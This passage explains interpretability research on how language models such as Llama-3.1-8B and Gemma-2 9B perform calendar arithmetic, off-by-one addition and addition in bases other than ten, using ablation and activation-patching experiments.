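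Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's total. The researchers disabled these neurons in one test and all the others in the layer in a separate test. For months, weekdays and hours, the results cover only questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons disabled | All others in the layer disabled | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
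| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The same few neurons therefore matter in all four tasks. They fall into groups, each handling one of the circles. Two of the neurons deal with whether the total is odd or even. Without those two, the model became more likely to name a month next to the right one.

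Another experiment is less convincing. The researchers tried to change the total by moving the activations around the circles, so that the model would answer "four months after March" with June instead of July. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for some questions. Goodfire acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete.

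The second step, converting 14 to February, remains unexplained, and the model makes most of its mistakes there. It correctly answered all of the month questions with a total of 12 or less, 68% of those with a total from 13 to 24, and 31% of those with a total from 25 to 36. Even when its answer was wrong, the model had often found the right total. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June.

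The whole process resembles the conversion route. It also resembles the correction route if the model gets from 14 to February by subtracting 12. But the model may just have memorised which month goes with each total. The totals in these questions run only from 2 to 36, so it would need to memorise the months for only 35 totals.

Some evidence suggests that the second step is not general. Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B for remainders directly, in the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?". It did worse on these questions than on the ones about months, even when the totals were in the same range. The model evidently has a way of converting a total to a month that it doesn't use when asked for the remainder after dividing by 12. Its addition works across tasks, but these results don't suggest that it can work with any cycle length it is given, as converting to base 9 would require.

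Questions about months do not test arithmetic in other bases. They contain no base-12 numerals, they involve only one column, and the calendar is far more familiar than base-9 addition. But they show that a model can use base 10 as an intermediate step without writing anything down. GPT-4's direct answers in 2023 could have involved hidden steps of the same kind, which would have given it more chances to make a mistake.

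The study covers only one model and only questions that go forward in time. The weekday results are also harder to interpret, because in one experiment the model seemed to count Monday as 5, while another worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Off-by-one addition

Ye and colleagues studied how a model learns to adjust a decimal sum. They showed models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, without stating the rule, and then asked for 3 + 3. A model that has picked up the pattern adds normally and then adds 1, so it answers 7.

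The researchers tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the right answer out of the examples so the models couldn't copy it. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight.

To find the parts responsible, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2 9B on two versions of each prompt, one with ordinary sums as examples and one with off-by-one sums. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from the first run into the second. If this changed the answer from 7 back towards 6, the head had helped to add the extra 1. They found that 18 of the model's 672 attention heads mattered, and that these fell into three groups.

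The proposed mechanism has three steps. When the model reads "1 + 1 =", it predicts 2, but the example gives 3, and eight attention heads record the difference at that point. When the model reaches "3 + 3 =", six other heads retrieve the recorded difference and push the answer up by 1. Four heads near the end of the model then help determine the final answer.

The six heads in the middle of this sequence are essential. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model solved 86% of the off-by-one problems. When the researchers replaced the six heads' output with their output from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting their output to zero had the same effect, but replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

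The heads also work outside the original problem. The researchers added the output of these six heads, and of three weaker ones, while the model was completing the much simpler sequence "2=2, 3=". This shifted the model's prediction from 3 towards 4. Each head contributed something different. For example, one favoured the original number plus one, and another made the original number less likely.

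Researchers can estimate the model's provisional answer at each layer. These answers were similar for the two kinds of prompt until about layer 25 of 42, then began to diverge, which suggests that the model does ordinary addition first.

Ye and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The explanation is incomplete because the 18 heads account for 78% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt in Gemma, and the researchers did not study the neurons in detail.

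### From off-by-one addition to other bases

Under the correction formula, a base-9 problem whose only carry comes from the units column requires adding 1 to the decimal sum. Other bases need a different adjustment. The sum 27 + 16 has a single carry in every base from 8 to 12.

| Base | 27 + 16 | Difference from the decimal sum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | +2 |
| 9 | 44 | +1 |
| 10 | 43 | 0 |
| 11 | 42 | −1 |
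| 12 | 41 | −2 |

Ye and colleagues tested all four of these differences as fixed adjustments, using examples in which every answer was too high or too low by the same amount. The models generally did worse with larger adjustments, but Gemma also did well with +10 and −10. In base 9, a carry out of only the second column requires an adjustment of +10.

Making a fixed adjustment is easier than adding in another base, because the same adjustment applies to every sum. In base 9, the model must add 1 only when the units column carries, so it would have to learn both the size of the adjustment and when to make it.

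Gemma mostly failed to learn the condition. In the base-8 experiment described earlier, it got most sums wrong when the units column carried. The prompts didn't mention base 8, so the model had to work out the rule from the solved examples.

The model's mistakes show that it had learned little of the rule. In 100 of the 300 test problems, the units digits added up to eight or nine, as in 13 + 35. In 84 of these, the model kept the units digit of the decimal sum, so its answer ended in 8 or 9, which are not digits in base 8. It changed the first digit in 16 of those 84 answers. In the 100 problems without a carry, it changed the decimal sum unnecessarily seven times.

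When the researchers disabled the six heads from off-by-one addition, Gemma gave the unchanged decimal sum on all 300 problems. Its scores on sums with a carry fell to zero, and its score on sums without one rose from 93 to 100. The heads were therefore necessary for both the correct and the incorrect adjustments Gemma had made to the decimal sum.

This is good evidence that Gemma used a crude form of the correction route, but it is indirect because the researchers traced the order of the steps only for off-by-one addition and present their base-8 algorithm as one possibility. They also tried bases 6, 7 and 9, again with examples, and disabling the heads lowered accuracy wherever the model had some success.

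The results also help explain how a model can score above zero in another base without a general procedure. Gemma's correct answers to sums with a carry came from a mechanism that also shifts letters in a simple code and changes the answers to multiple-choice questions. The mechanism contains nothing specific to carrying, and nothing in the model reliably controlled when it was used.

### Adding in other bases without examples

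Outside base 10, these experiments suggest that Llama-3.1-8B uses something like the conversion route for calendar questions, and that Gemma-2 9B uses a partial correction route for base-8 sums when given examples. None found column addition with the base as an input, but none looked for it in a model that adds reliably in several bases, where it would be most likely to occur.

These studies also don't trace how a large model adds in base 9 or base 11 when the prompt only names the base, as in Wu and colleagues' main experiment. A researcher could do this with the method that Feucht and colleagues used for calendar months, by copying activations from 27 + 62 in base 9 into an ordinary decimal sum and seeing which number comes out. An answer of 81 would suggest that the model converts the numbers to decimal before adding them, while 89 would suggest that it adds them as if they were decimal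 and then corrects the result. If the model adds in base-9 columns, 100 should appear without 81 or 89.

The researcher would also need to change the intermediate number and check that the base-9 answer changes with it. A model trained on so much decimal addition might compute 89 whenever the input contains 27 + 62, and then not use it.

Such an experiment needs an openly available model that solves many base-9 sums without writing out its steps. Even GPT-4 struggled to do this in 2023. If a model succeeds only when it writes out its steps, the researcher would have to trace each step separately, because much of the method would be in the written text.
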